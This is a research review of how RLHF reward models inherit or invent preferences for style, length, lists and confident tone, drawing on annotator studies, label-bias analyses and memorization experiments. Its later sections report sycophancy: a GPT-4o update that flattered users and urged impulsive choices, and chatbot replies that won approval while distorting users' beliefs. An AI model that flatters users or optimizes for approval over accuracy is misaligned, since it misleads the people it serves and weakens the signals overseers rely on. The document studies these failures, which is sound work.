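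With one feature for quality and one for style, the result is short enough to write out. Let m_q and m_s be the average lead of the chosen response over the rejected one in quality and in style, and let r be the correlation between the two differences, with both on a scale where a typical difference is 1. As long as the gaps in score are small, training ends at

weight on quality = 2(m_q − r·m_s) / (1 − r²)

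weight on style = 2(m_s − r·m_q) / (1 − r²)

Style can get a weight in two ways, through an average tilt or through its correlation with quality. If style and quality are unrelated, r is 0 and the weight on style is 2m_s. When the longer answer wins 53 times in 100 and loses 47, m_s is 0.06 and the weight is 0.12, the same figure as before. Moya and colleagues call the second way leakage. It can happen even when the chosen responses are no more stylish on average. With m_s = 0, m_q = 0.3 and r = 0.5, the weight on style is −0.4, so the grader lowers the score for style. Better responses in this set tend to be more stylish, so if the chosen responses are better but no more stylish, style must have counted against a response.

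Moya and colleagues prove that the weight on style is nonzero for almost every combination of these numbers, except when the two terms cancel, with m_s equal to r·m_q. This exception is important because it occurs when annotators judge by quality alone, though the paper sets it aside as a coincidence. Suppose the annotators' true weights are 0.6 for quality and 0 for style, with r = 0.5. Then m_q is 0.3, m_s is 0.15, and the formulas return exactly 0.6 and 0. It is therefore too strong, as a general rule, to say that a model will put weight on looking good even if the labels perfectly match how good the responses are. One of the paper's authors says this in a discussion under *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post about the paper.

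A grader is much more likely to rely on style when it can't measure quality exactly. Suppose the annotators are the same, but the grader's estimate of quality contains as much random error as there is real variation in quality, while its measure of style is perfect. The same calculation then gives a weight of 0.26 to the estimate of quality and 0.17 to style, because style helps the grader predict the quality it can't measure. This effect doesn't depend on anyone's taste, and more labels won't help unless the grader also gets better at measuring quality.

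The experiments fit this explanation. In one, Moya and colleagues trained a small neural network on artificial data in which the quality features were noisy and a shortcut feature was much less noisy. When they reversed the link between the shortcut and quality, the network picked the better option only about 25% of the time, well below chance. According to the post, that figure barely changed as the training set grew from 2,000 pairs to 128,000.

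In another experiment, the researchers used DPO to fine-tune a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, on 5,000 comparisons of invented hotels. Price, distance, star rating and amenities determined which hotel was better. Other details, such as the age of the building and the size of the lobby, had no effect on quality but correlated with it almost perfectly. The labels were all correct and reflected no preference for these irrelevant details. The model chose the better hotel 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant details no longer correlated with quality, and 64% when the correlation was reversed.

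The 92% is a reminder that a spurious feature does little harm while it keeps predicting quality. Moya and colleagues divide a model's error in use into a part that comes from having too few examples, which shrinks as the data grow, and a part that comes from the change in conditions, which doesn't. For a reward model such a change is likely, because the policy it trains will start to write in whatever style scores well. (They also propose a correction, which is to add pairs of equally good responses and pick the winner at random, and Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, look for the pairs that help most.)

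The formulas are harder to apply to a real training set. They are accurate while score gaps stay below about 1, but a pair on which 95% of annotators agree has a gap of 2.9. They also assume that training has converged on the best fit, but developers often stop early. The bigger obstacle is that no dataset records true quality, so nobody can look up m_q or r. Researchers decide which features are spurious in the simulations, but Moya and colleagues acknowledge that spurious features are entangled with the others in real data. The theory explains how a grader could come to reward style, but it can't show how much of a given grader's preference for long answers arose that way.

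### When a model supplies the labels

A model that labels training pairs can have a tilt of its own. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, call such a model the teacher and ask how far its labels lead training astray. Each training step uses a batch of labelled pairs to compute a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the grader's weights. Let B be the size of the difference between the average gradient that the teacher's labels would give and the one that people's labels would give. With N teacher labels in a batch, the expected squared error of the gradient is

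B² + σ_f²/N

where σ_f² measures how much the gradient varies from one pair to the next. With n human labels instead, the error is σ²/n, which has no fixed part. Larger batches of teacher labels reduce the second term and leave B² where it was.

Two teachers with the same error rate can have different values of B. Suppose people are indifferent to lists, so they pick the response with a list half the time, and two teachers each disagree with people on 10% of pairs. The first teacher makes its mistakes at random and also picks the list half the time. The second makes all its mistakes in favour of the list, so it picks the list 60% of the time. At the start of training, when the grader gives every response an even chance, B for the list feature is 0 with the first teacher and 0.1 with the second.

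The squared error for the second teacher therefore can't fall below 0.01, even with a million labels per batch. Twenty-five human labels are enough to reach that error, and 100 bring it down to 0.0025. Both teachers agree with people 90% of the time, so a high agreement rate, like GPT-4's with people on WildGuardMix, doesn't show whether a teacher is careless or biased.

According to Frankel and colleagues, a large supply of model labels is still better than a few human ones when B is small, because the human labels have more random error. Their method combines the two and relies more on the human labels as its estimate of B grows. In a simulated test, the best setting used almost only teacher labels when the teacher was unbiased, and a mixture of teacher and human labels when it was biased.

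This model assumes the human labels are correct. If people and the teacher are equally biased towards lists, B is zero, but the grader still learns to reward lists.

### Selection makes a small weight visible

A reward model with a modest weight on style may look acceptable when it judges one pair at a time. The effect grows when a developer uses it to pick the best of many responses. Suppose that

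reward = quality + 0.5 × style

and that quality and style vary independently among a policy's responses, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Given two random responses, this reward model picks the more stylish one about 65% of the time.

Suppose the policy writes 16 responses and we keep the one with the highest reward. The reward has a variance of 1 + 0.25 = 1.25, so its standard deviation is 1.118. The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest reward averages 1.97. Each point of reward corresponds to an expected 1/1.25 = 0.8 points of quality and 0.5/1.25 = 0.4 points of style, so the chosen response averages 1.58 in quality and 0.79 in style.

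If the reward had been quality alone, the winner would have averaged 1.77 in quality and 0 in style. The developer loses about a tenth of the possible gain in quality, which might go unnoticed, while the style of what users see shifts by most of a standard deviation. Even a weight of 0.12 on style shifts style by 0.21 and lowers quality by only about 0.01.

Training the policy can shift its responses further. Lamparth and colleagues give the standard result that, when training penalizes drift from the original policy, the ideal policy multiplies the original probability of each response by e^(reward/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. This β is unrelated to the one for an annotator's carefulness. In the example, training raises average quality by 1/β standard deviations and average style by 0.5/β. At β = 0.5, the increases are 2 and 1, and halving β doubles both. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk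 cite a formal analysis by Shapira and colleagues of how training amplifies flattery. In that analysis too, the direction of the drift depends on how the trait and the learned reward vary together in the original policy's responses.

The size of the scores matters here, as well as their order. If careless labels shrink every gap between scores by a fifth, best-of-n still picks the same response, but a policy trained with the same β moves a fifth less. Lowering β can make up for that, but no value of β corrects a bias toward a style, because changing β scales the effects of quality and style together.

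The least realistic part of the example is the assumption that quality and style are independent. If stylish responses also tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, the highest-scoring of 16 responses averages 1.67 in quality and 1.34 in style. Selecting on quality alone would have raised style by 0.88, so only about a third of the shift in style is due to the reward model's weight on it. Quality does not fall in either version as the number of responses grows. To produce the fall that *From Curiosity to Caution* describes, the example would need another feature, such as a trait that is usually absent but occasionally earns an extremely high score.

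## What people reward when they label

A grader can inherit a preference for confident or flattering text from its annotators only if they have one. Researchers have looked for such preferences by changing one trait of a response and checking whether the labels change, and by asking annotators to explain their choices. The two methods give quite different results.

### Confident text and missed errors

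Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, ran an early experiment in which crowdworkers, people who do short paid tasks online, judged news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group scored each response from 1 to 5 on whatever criteria they thought important. A separate group answered yes or no to questions about ten kinds of error, such as whether the response got facts wrong, misrepresented the request, repeated itself or refused a reasonable request. Separating the groups was sensible because looking for mistakes changes what people reward. When the error-checkers also gave overall scores, those scores followed the errors more closely than the first group's did.

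The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the first group's scores. Refusals lowered scores the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the request lowered them much less. Four kinds of error had no measurable effect, but they appeared in under 1% of responses, so the experiment could hardly have detected an effect.

For a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues added hidden instructions that told the models to sound authoritative or unsure, or to use complex or simple language. Since an instruction might also change how many mistakes a model really makes, the three authors marked 300 examples for each error type themselves and used their own marks as the standard. These are the rates of factual error, leaving out responses that refused to answer:

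| Instruction to the model | Error rate according to crowdworkers | Error rate according to the authors |
|---|---|---|
| Sound unsure | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authors found about twice the error rate in the assertive responses as in the hesitant ones, but the crowdworkers' marks put the assertive responses' error rate at less than a third of the hesitant ones'. A grader trained on the crowdworkers' marks would learn that confident text is more accurate, although it was less accurate in this sample.

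The authors' error rates are rough. If they spread the 300 examples evenly over the five versions, each got about 60, and the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is only two errors or so. They also knew what they were testing, and they concede that their marks are not strictly unbiased. But neither problem easily explains why they found eleven times as many factual errors in the assertive text as the crowdworkers did. The crowdworkers' haste might explain it. Their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but the job paid 60 pence per pair of responses and median earnings were over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes.

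Assertiveness also correlated with overall quality scores (0.68), as did complexity (0.53). Assertiveness may raise the scores, or people may perceive better responses as more assertive. Hosking and colleagues offer preliminary evidence that training on preferences makes models more assertive. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained by reinforcement learning on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than Cohere's Command 52B at the same quality score. But the two models differ in too many other ways for this comparison to show that preference training caused the difference.

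Later work suggests that conversation makes people easier to mislead. In the final trials of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), an assistant always argued for an incorrect answer. People agreed with it 42% of the time when they could talk to it, and 17% when they saw only a fixed hint. An assistant that had given good advice earlier was more persuasive, but only if people had received feedback on their earlier answers. Annotators who chat with a model before judging it may therefore be easier to mislead than those who read a finished response.

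### The reasons annotators give

HelpSteer2-Preference instructed its annotators to focus on substance. They were to consider first whether a response followed the prompt, then its correctness, formatting and clarity. They were to prefer the response that expressed uncertainty when a question had no definite answer, and the shorter response when two were otherwise equal. Their justifications were usually about four sentences long.

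Wang and colleagues took one justification for each of 6,618 pairs, from an annotator who had agreed with the overall verdict, and used a language model to classify what each one discussed. Of these justifications, 77.5% mentioned helpfulness and 61.4% mentioned correctness. Only 5.9% mentioned stylistic factors, and 1.4% mentioned sycophantic ones, meaning that a response agreed with the user's views or copied the user's writing style. They see this as a sign that the instructions worked.

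In this analysis, "stylistic" covers only ten qualities of tone, such as friendliness, humour and authority. Wang and colleagues counted structure (13.5%), conciseness (19.7%) and good writing (38%) under other headings. They also instructed annotators to reward good formatting, and gave them a sample justification that praises a response's "style and formatting".

Only 0.3% of justifications mentioned an authoritative tone. This is compatible with the finding that crowdworkers overlooked errors in assertive text. Someone who believes a response because it sounds confident will sincerely write that it is more accurate, and that comment will be counted under correctness.

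Psychologists have long doubted that people can say what determined a choice. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson with four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody gave position as a reason. HelpSteer2-Preference has a much milder skew. Annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. This could be because stronger models wrote more of the second responses. But if position did influence annotators, their justifications probably wouldn't mention it.

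Wu also tested explanations directly. Fifty crowdworkers compared chatbot responses and then explained their choices, but in 200 cases the explanation page presented the response they had rejected as the one they had picked. The workers noticed 9% of these swaps. One worker had chosen a reasonable account of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it for being "specific and accurate".

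A fluent explanation therefore doesn't prove that its reasons produced the choice. Still, Wu made the swap hard to notice by showing only one response, and some workers who missed it gave reasons that fitted their original choice. NVIDIA's annotators discussed both responses in 98% of their justifications, so they were at least comparing the right texts. Although the 5.9% figure is good evidence of what they were trying to judge, it only weakly indicates what influenced their choices.

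### Why annotators disagree

NVIDIA's filters removed many of the pairs on which annotators disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, went back to the individual labels in HelpSteer2, and in MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each. Annotators disagreed about the winner in 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs and 39% of MultiPref's, even after the researchers set aside pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers read samples of these pairs and identified ten causes, of which these are the main ones:

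| Cause of disagreement | Example or explanation | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Asked to pretend to be a database server, one model describes the server and another acts as one | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 356 words or 53 on whether gold or silver makes a better gift | 38% | 44% |
| Format | Lists, headings or plain paragraphs | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | Two recipes for refried beans in the style of "Jabberwocky" | 14% | 22% |
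| Technical level | Two explanations of Schrödinger's cat for different readers | 10% | 10% |
| Whether to refuse for safety | A question about physically disciplining a pet | 16% | 0% |
| Which refusal is better | One response corrects a prejudiced question and the other also apologizes | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | One annotator overlooks a mistake or minds it less | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one pair can have several causes.

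Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement among annotators comes from individual taste. Earlier work found that annotators as a group tend to prefer longer responses, but Zhang and colleagues found that individuals often disagree about length.

Reward models tend to lose information about annotator disagreement. Zhang and colleagues tested a 27-billion-parameter reward model from the Skywork group on MultiPref. It gave its favoured response an 84% chance of winning on average when annotators agreed, and still gave it 76% when most annotators called the pair a tie. The researchers' own reward models were about as decisive on pairs that divided annotators as on pairs that didn't, even when trained on every annotator's label instead of the majority's. A policy trained on such scores gets nearly as much reward for a response that only some people prefer as for one that everyone prefers.

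Labels don't reflect only settled taste, because the same person often judges the same responses differently when the format changes. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 people on a graduate course judge the same responses twice, once by rating each from 1 to 5 and once by picking the better of two. Each person's two verdicts matched 60% of the time, hardly more than the 59% at which two different people matched when picking. If "no preference" counts as compatible with either winner, the figures are 88% and 81%. The amount of disagreement about a pair in one format correlated at only 0.2 with the amount in the other. Dsouza and Kovatchev deliberately left "quality" undefined, which may have made people less consistent, but many real annotation projects are vague too.

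Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that some labels express no preference, because people asked for an opinion they don't hold will make one up. In two preference datasets, the inconsistency leaned in particular directions rather than being random, and removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment about harm for 18.6% of prompts. A developer who keeps every dissenting label to respect differences in taste therefore also keeps the labels that express no preference.

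### Who the annotators are and how they work

Developers influence which preferences enter the data when they choose annotators. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes how OpenAI hired annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against a candidate, and the researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Agreement among annotators chosen this way is partly a result of the hiring.

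Evidence on how annotators' backgrounds affect their labels is mostly indirect. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that Anthropic's annotators have been largely white crowdworkers. That alone doesn't show that other people would have chosen differently. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite research in which annotators' identities and beliefs affected which texts they called toxic. It's unclear how far this applies to tasks such as comparing two explanations of photosynthesis.

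Expertise and effort are easier to measure than taste. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 165 American crowdworkers on text-labelling tasks from 14 published papers. The crowdworkers agreed with the human coders less often than language models did, on both easy and hard tasks. The tasks came with written definitions, so the shortfall seems to reflect a lack of skill or care. Training or better pay might reduce it, but neither would remove a difference in taste.

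Much less is known about how working conditions affect labels. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that preference datasets usually leave out how long annotators had been working, when they took breaks and what they had read beforehand. Without such records, outsiders can't test whether strain biases the labels. Lambert lists a related open question, whether repeatedly labelling preferences changes what a person prefers.

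### Annotators who ask a chatbot

Crowdworkers can also use a language model to do the labeling for them. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites one estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers rely on language models when producing text. It also cites a survey of participants on Prolific, the site where Hosking and Wu both recruited, in which 34% said they used language models for open-ended questions. Both figures concern writing. Choosing the better of two responses takes less effort, so annotators have less reason to use a model, though reading two long answers on an unfamiliar subject may be tedious enough to tempt them. Projects that require a written justification give them another reason to use one.

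When an annotator copies a chatbot's verdict, the label comes from a model, but the dataset attributes it to a person. Quality checks based on agreement could make this worse. Two annotators who consult the same chatbot will probably agree more often than two who judge for themselves, so a filter that keeps the three closest verdicts, like NVIDIA's, will tend to keep the copied ones.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* describes a labeling task that disabled copying and pasting and included checks for bots. The crowdworkers agreed poorly with the coders, which suggests that few of them cheated, since anyone who copied a good model's answers should have matched the coders about as well as the models did. This result is little evidence about cheating in projects without those safeguards.

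### Users as annotators

People who use a chatbot also label its responses when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and anger, and urge them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

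OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The user trial measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, whether users approved, so it would count flattery as an improvement if users liked it.

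The episode shows that a sycophantic model can pass a large developer's tests and reach the public, but not how much the thumbs ratings contributed. OpenAI made several changes together, reversed them together, and reported no version trained without the ratings. It wrote that the changes "may have" combined to tip the balance and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. OpenAI's two accounts also leave it unclear how new the practice was. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days before the other account, describes thumbs ratings as part of how OpenAI normally teaches its models, and attributes the update's sycophancy to too much attention to short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, formerly of OpenAI, took the later account to mean that this was the first reward based on such ratings. In a comment reproduced in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, Lowe called any use of thumbs-up data risky.

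OpenAI's explanation depends on users rating agreeable responses more highly, and others have tested this. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined thumbs ratings of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. Conversations in which Claude risked distorting users' beliefs, or making value judgements and decisions for them, had a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief. The share was well below average when users had acted on Claude's words or judgements, which they often regretted. However, users choose which conversations to rate, and the data don't show how they would have rated a franker reply.

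In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), Naveed and Fain randomly assigned 200 people to discuss subjects such as a four-day working week with one of four versions of the same chatbot. On five-point scales, people rated the version told to put accuracy before agreement about 0.8 points lower for respect and 0.6 lower for satisfaction than the ordinary version, which had no special instructions. In a separate test where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the version told to prioritize accuracy ended up with the right answer 82% of the time, compared with 60% for the ordinary version.

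But the two versions told to be sycophantic didn't get significantly higher ratings than the ordinary one. That may be because the ordinary one already sided with users on 72–80% of questions in tests where 50% would be neutral. Some participants in *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) distrusted a sycophantic assistant and likened it to a "yes man". The evidence that disagreement lowers approval is therefore stronger than the evidence that extra flattery raises it. But Naveed and Fain's instructions changed tone as well as agreement, so people may have disliked the accurate version's tone rather than its disagreement.

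A reward model doesn't necessarily inherit a bias in users' ratings. Sharma and colleagues took a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses, and used it to choose among up to 32 responses to each of 360 prompts designed to invite the behaviour that users had rated highly. Increasing the number of responses to choose from had little effect on how often the chosen response showed that behaviour, so the reward model neither favoured it as users had nor penalized it.

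## How the origin and style of the responses shape what is learned

A grader learns annotators' tastes only from the pairs they label. It can't learn that an annotator dislikes refusals if none of the responses refuse. It can also learn a preference the annotators don't have. If the better chatbots happen to use bullet points, for example, annotators with no opinion about bullet points will still keep choosing responses that contain them. To find out where a grader's preferences come from, researchers have described its training pairs, compared them with the finished grader's preferences and, in a few cases, changed the pairs and retrained it.

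### Describing a preference set in words

Because 50,000 pairs are too many for a person to read, *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to look for rules that explain the annotators' choices. The model sees one labelled pair at a time and proposes rules that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method then merges nearly identical rules, has a model apply each remaining rule to every pair, and counts how often the rule picks the response that the annotator chose. The name refers to constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles first and a model then labels pairs by following them.

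Findeis and colleagues looked for biases by testing rules on about 13,000 pairs of responses from three datasets. A rule favouring numbered lists fitted the labels in all three. Where the rule applied, the list won 73% of the time in AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers that people had compared, 72% in PRISM, and 62% in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on the answers of two anonymous chatbots. A response that put neutrality ahead of information won 58% of the time in PRISM but only 41% in Chatbot Arena, so reward models trained on the two sets would learn opposite preferences. The topics may explain this difference, even if the two groups of users have similar values. PRISM invited many of its users to discuss controversial subjects, where a neutral answer makes more sense, and the neutrality rule applied to 46% of its pairs, compared with 10% in Chatbot Arena.

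In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences that a dataset can measure from those that its annotators express. They use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks a text's internal representation into features. Only a few features are active at once, which makes each one easy to describe. If the paired responses in a dataset never differ in a feature, the labels can't show what annotators think of it. Across seven datasets, Movva and colleagues trace most of the preference signal to a small number of features. They also find that Chatbot Arena's users tend to vote against refusals, often in favour of toxic content. Relabelling the harmful examples improved safety by 37% without reducing general performance, so the original votes had affected the models trained on them.

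Without an intervention of that kind, a description in words only lists possible reasons for a choice. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. Most people would guess that the student wanted small classes, and nobody would guess that the student preferred names earlier in the alphabet, but the Bradley–Terry model treats the two explanations as equally plausible. The paper's method named 15 dimensions on which chatbots' responses differ, but together these captured only 6% of the variation between responses. Some of the remaining variation will correlate with the named traits and could be the real reason for a choice. Findeis and colleagues give a similar warning about their rules, since several sets may fit the same labels equally well.

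*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) studies two reward models from the OpenAssistant project. One was trained on three older datasets, and the other on those three plus Anthropic's set of 160,800 pairs about helpfulness and harmlessness. GPT-4 Turbo tagged every response for 19 features, and a regression estimated how many points each feature added to the reward model's score, which runs from about −8 to 6.

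The reward for harmlessness rose from −0.85 points in the first model to 2.09 in the second, as Anthropic's pairs were intended to achieve. The reward for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Someone who tested only the second model might blame Anthropic's annotators for the fact that it rewards eloquence, but the first model rewarded eloquence more.

The second model also preferred the rejected response in 26% of Anthropic's pairs, even though it had trained on them. GPT-4 Turbo often agreed with the reward models. When it judged one response better, it agreed with the annotators on 86% of the pairs where both reward models matched the annotators' label, and on 34% of the pairs where both contradicted it. Some of the labels in the second group are probably careless mistakes, which training averages out. The reward models and GPT-4 Turbo may also share a preference that the annotators did not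 have.

### Matching graders to their data

If a grader learns its preferences from imbalances in the training pairs, it should give higher scores to responses with traits that are more common among chosen responses than rejected ones. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report data that can test this in *From Lists to Emojis*. They counted six traits of format and tone in the chosen and rejected responses of several datasets. They also collected model-written responses that had a given trait, removed it, and recorded how often each grader preferred the version with the trait, using 200 pairs per trait.

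Two of the graders were trained on datasets included in the count. FsfairX is an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model trained on Preference 700K, a mixture also used to train ArmoRM. Zephyr is an implicit reward model trained on a version of UltraFeedback.

| Trait | Preference 700K: share of chosen / rejected responses | FsfairX prefers the version with the trait | UltraFeedback: share of chosen / rejected responses | Zephyr prefers the version with the trait |
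|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | 2.4% / 1.7% | 95.5% | 3.2% / 2.6% | 37.5% |
| List | 15.0% / 10.8% | 68.5% | 34.5% / 27.9% | 50% |
| Emoji | 0.5% / 0.6% | 15% | 1.1% / 1.0% | 26.5% |
| Exclamation mark | 15.4% / 15.9% | 28.5% | 22.5% / 24.0% | 72% |
| Link | 2.2% / 1.9% | 64.5% | 3.2% / 2.3% | 58% |
| Affirmative opening ("Sure, …") | 5.6% / 5.2% | 59.5% | 10.9% / 11.7% | 21% |

FsfairX's preferences match its training data on all six traits. It favors the four that are more common among chosen responses and disfavors the two that are rarer. Zephyr's preferences match on only two, links and affirmative openings. Zhang and colleagues describe Zephyr's preference for exclamation marks as consistent with its training data, but in their own count exclamation marks are slightly more common among the rejected responses. The two models differ in base model, training method and data, so it's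 hard to say why Zephyr's match is so much worse.

Even for FsfairX, the imbalance predicts only the direction of the preference. Bold text and lists are both about 1.4 times as common among chosen responses, yet FsfairX prefers bold text 95.5% of the time and lists 68.5%. The percentages measure how often the version with the trait wins, not by how much. The two versions of a response are otherwise identical, so the bold one would win as often with a bonus of 0.01 points as with a bonus of 1. The 95.5% figure therefore doesn't show how much bad content bold text could make up for.

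### Five traits and two rewrites

Bharadwaj and colleagues compared graders with people on the same counterfactual pairs, and then looked at the data that the graders had learned from. They chose five traits that they suspected graders of rewarding too much:

- length, meaning extra words with no extra information
- structure, meaning lists
- jargon
- sycophancy, meaning agreement with whatever the user believes
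- vagueness, meaning many broad claims instead of a few specific ones

Changing one trait of an answer and nothing else is difficult. If GPT-4o adds jargon to an answer, it may also repair a clumsy sentence, and the new version could then win because of the repair. So the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite every answer twice, first to add the trait and then to remove it from the new version. They discarded the original and compared the two rewrites, which should share any side effects of rewriting. In the paper's jargon example, exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" in the plain version and "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis" in the other.

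Three people judged each pair. They were crowdworkers for four of the traits, but the vagueness pairs were answers to questions about research on language technology, so the authors judged those themselves. Four reward models, all trained on Skywork 80K v0.2, scored the same pairs. Averaged over the five traits, they disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases.

The gap between reward models and people varies by trait. Both preferred the structured version about nine times in ten. The reward models also favored padding, choosing the padded version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. With jargon, people chose the technical version only 20.9% of the time and the reward models chose it 47.5% of the time, which looks more like insensitivity to jargon than a preference for it. If the models had picked the technical version at random at that rate, they would have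 disagreed with people on about 49% of pairs, and they actually disagreed on slightly over 50%.

The 39.4% also depends on how firm the human verdicts were. The paper gives an agreement score that counts a unanimous verdict as 1 and a two-to-one split as two thirds, so three people choosing at random would average 75%. The human judges scored 85.7% on vagueness and 80.7% on structure, but only 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length. On those last two traits, another three people might well have reached a different majority on many of the pairs, and any grader would often disagree with verdicts this unstable. The totals are more reliable. People disagreed about which padded answers were worse, but over 100 pairs they clearly tended to prefer the answers without padding, while the reward models tended to prefer the padded ones.

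Bharadwaj and colleagues used their sample of 2,500 Skywork pairs to check whether the models had learned these preferences from the training data. Structured responses beat unstructured ones 65.5% of the time, and responses with jargon beat those without it 54.4% of the time. They describe the winners as "human-chosen", but people labelled only about 9% of Skywork 80K, so a random sample of this size would contain about 235 human-labelled pairs. The 65.5% therefore mostly reflects the choices of GPT-4 and ArmoRM.

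In tests by Zhang and colleagues, ArmoRM scored the version with a list higher 50.5% of the time, which is about chance, and the version with bold text higher 98% of the time. Structured responses in the Skywork pairs may therefore have won because of their bold headings or better content rather than their lists.

In the paper's best-known comparison, the five traits correlated on average at −0.12 with people's preferences and at +0.36 with the reward models'. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that training turns slight patterns in the data into strong preferences. But both correlations come from the rewritten pairs, and the human preferences are those of the crowdworkers and the authors, not of whoever labelled the training set. The gap therefore shows that the models differ from these judges, but not that the models exaggerate patterns in their training labels.

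A third correlation, between each trait and the labels in the training sample, is more relevant to that question. For structure and jargon it was positive, so the models had something to exaggerate. For length, vagueness and sycophancy it was close to the figure for the human judges, who leaned against padding. The training labels apparently didn't favour long or vague answers, and the reward models favoured them anyway. Leakage from correlated traits could explain this, and so could the base model. (Wherever the preferences came from, more training could weaken them. Fine-tuning on pairs in which the rejected response had the trait made the models like it less.)

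### What reward models memorize

A reward model can get a training pair right by applying a general rule that also works on other pairs, or by memorizing that pair. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguished the two by training the same reward model many times on different parts of a dataset. Their measure, counterfactual memorization, is the average probability that the model gives to the chosen response when the pair was in its training data, minus the average when it wasn't. If those averages are 0.9 and 0.4, the score is 0.5, and the model had to memorize the pair. If both are 0.9, the score is 0, because a rule the model learned from other pairs already covered this one.

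For each of two datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY, Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models from Llama 3.2 1B, a small base model. Each run left out about a fifth of the users, so every pair was missing from five runs. COMMUNITY has about 137,000 pairs from users in India and the United States, and a single model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote all its responses. The researchers then annotated every response in both datasets for 84 features, such as politeness and complexity, and trained a small network to predict memorization from these features and the datasets' own records. The network explained 39% of the variation in memorization in PRISM and 33% in COMMUNITY.

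The strongest predictor of memorization was how much the annotator preferred the winner. After training on pairs with a wide margin, the reward models became very confident about them without improving much on similar unseen pairs. Memorizing these pairs is an easy way to lower the Bradley–Terry loss, but Verhoeven and colleagues argue that it is a waste and that a good reward model would memorize the close and controversial cases instead. In PRISM, some of the effect comes from the training method, which used the users' margins directly.

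Apart from the margin, the best predictor in PRISM was the chatbot's identity, and the reward models mostly favoured the same chatbots as people did. When a favoured chatbot lost an unseen pair, the reward models usually got it wrong, and they had to memorize such pairs to get them right. They behaved as if they recognized which chatbot had written a response and scored it by how good that chatbot's responses usually were, which is fairly accurate except when a favoured chatbot writes a bad response.

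People differ in what they like about a chatbot's text. Findeis and colleagues looked at PRISM users from one region who ranked the small model Mistral 7B unusually high, and the rules their method produced suggested that these users liked its concise answers. They had only 30 pairs, so this is more an illustration than a finding.

COMMUNITY had only one chatbot, so the reward models couldn't use the chatbot's identity. The features describing the user became the second most important group. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people who had at most finished secondary school. Nearly all of these people had joined in a second wave of recruitment, meant to bring in people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in these people's English or topics, and conclude that the reward models memorized a side effect of how the dataset was collected.

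This conclusion is less certain than the one about chatbots. Education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely, so the data can't separate their effects. If people with less schooling want different things from a chatbot, the reward models were learning a real difference in taste, which the second wave was meant to capture.

The same analysis shows that reward models learn rules of thumb about style. In PRISM, the preferred response in the most heavily memorized pairs was often very short, sometimes only one word. The models had learned to favor longer, more complex responses and had to memorize the exceptions. They also easily predicted that a response that complied would beat a refusal, and had to memorize the pairs in which the refusal won. On text they haven't seen, they rely on these rules.

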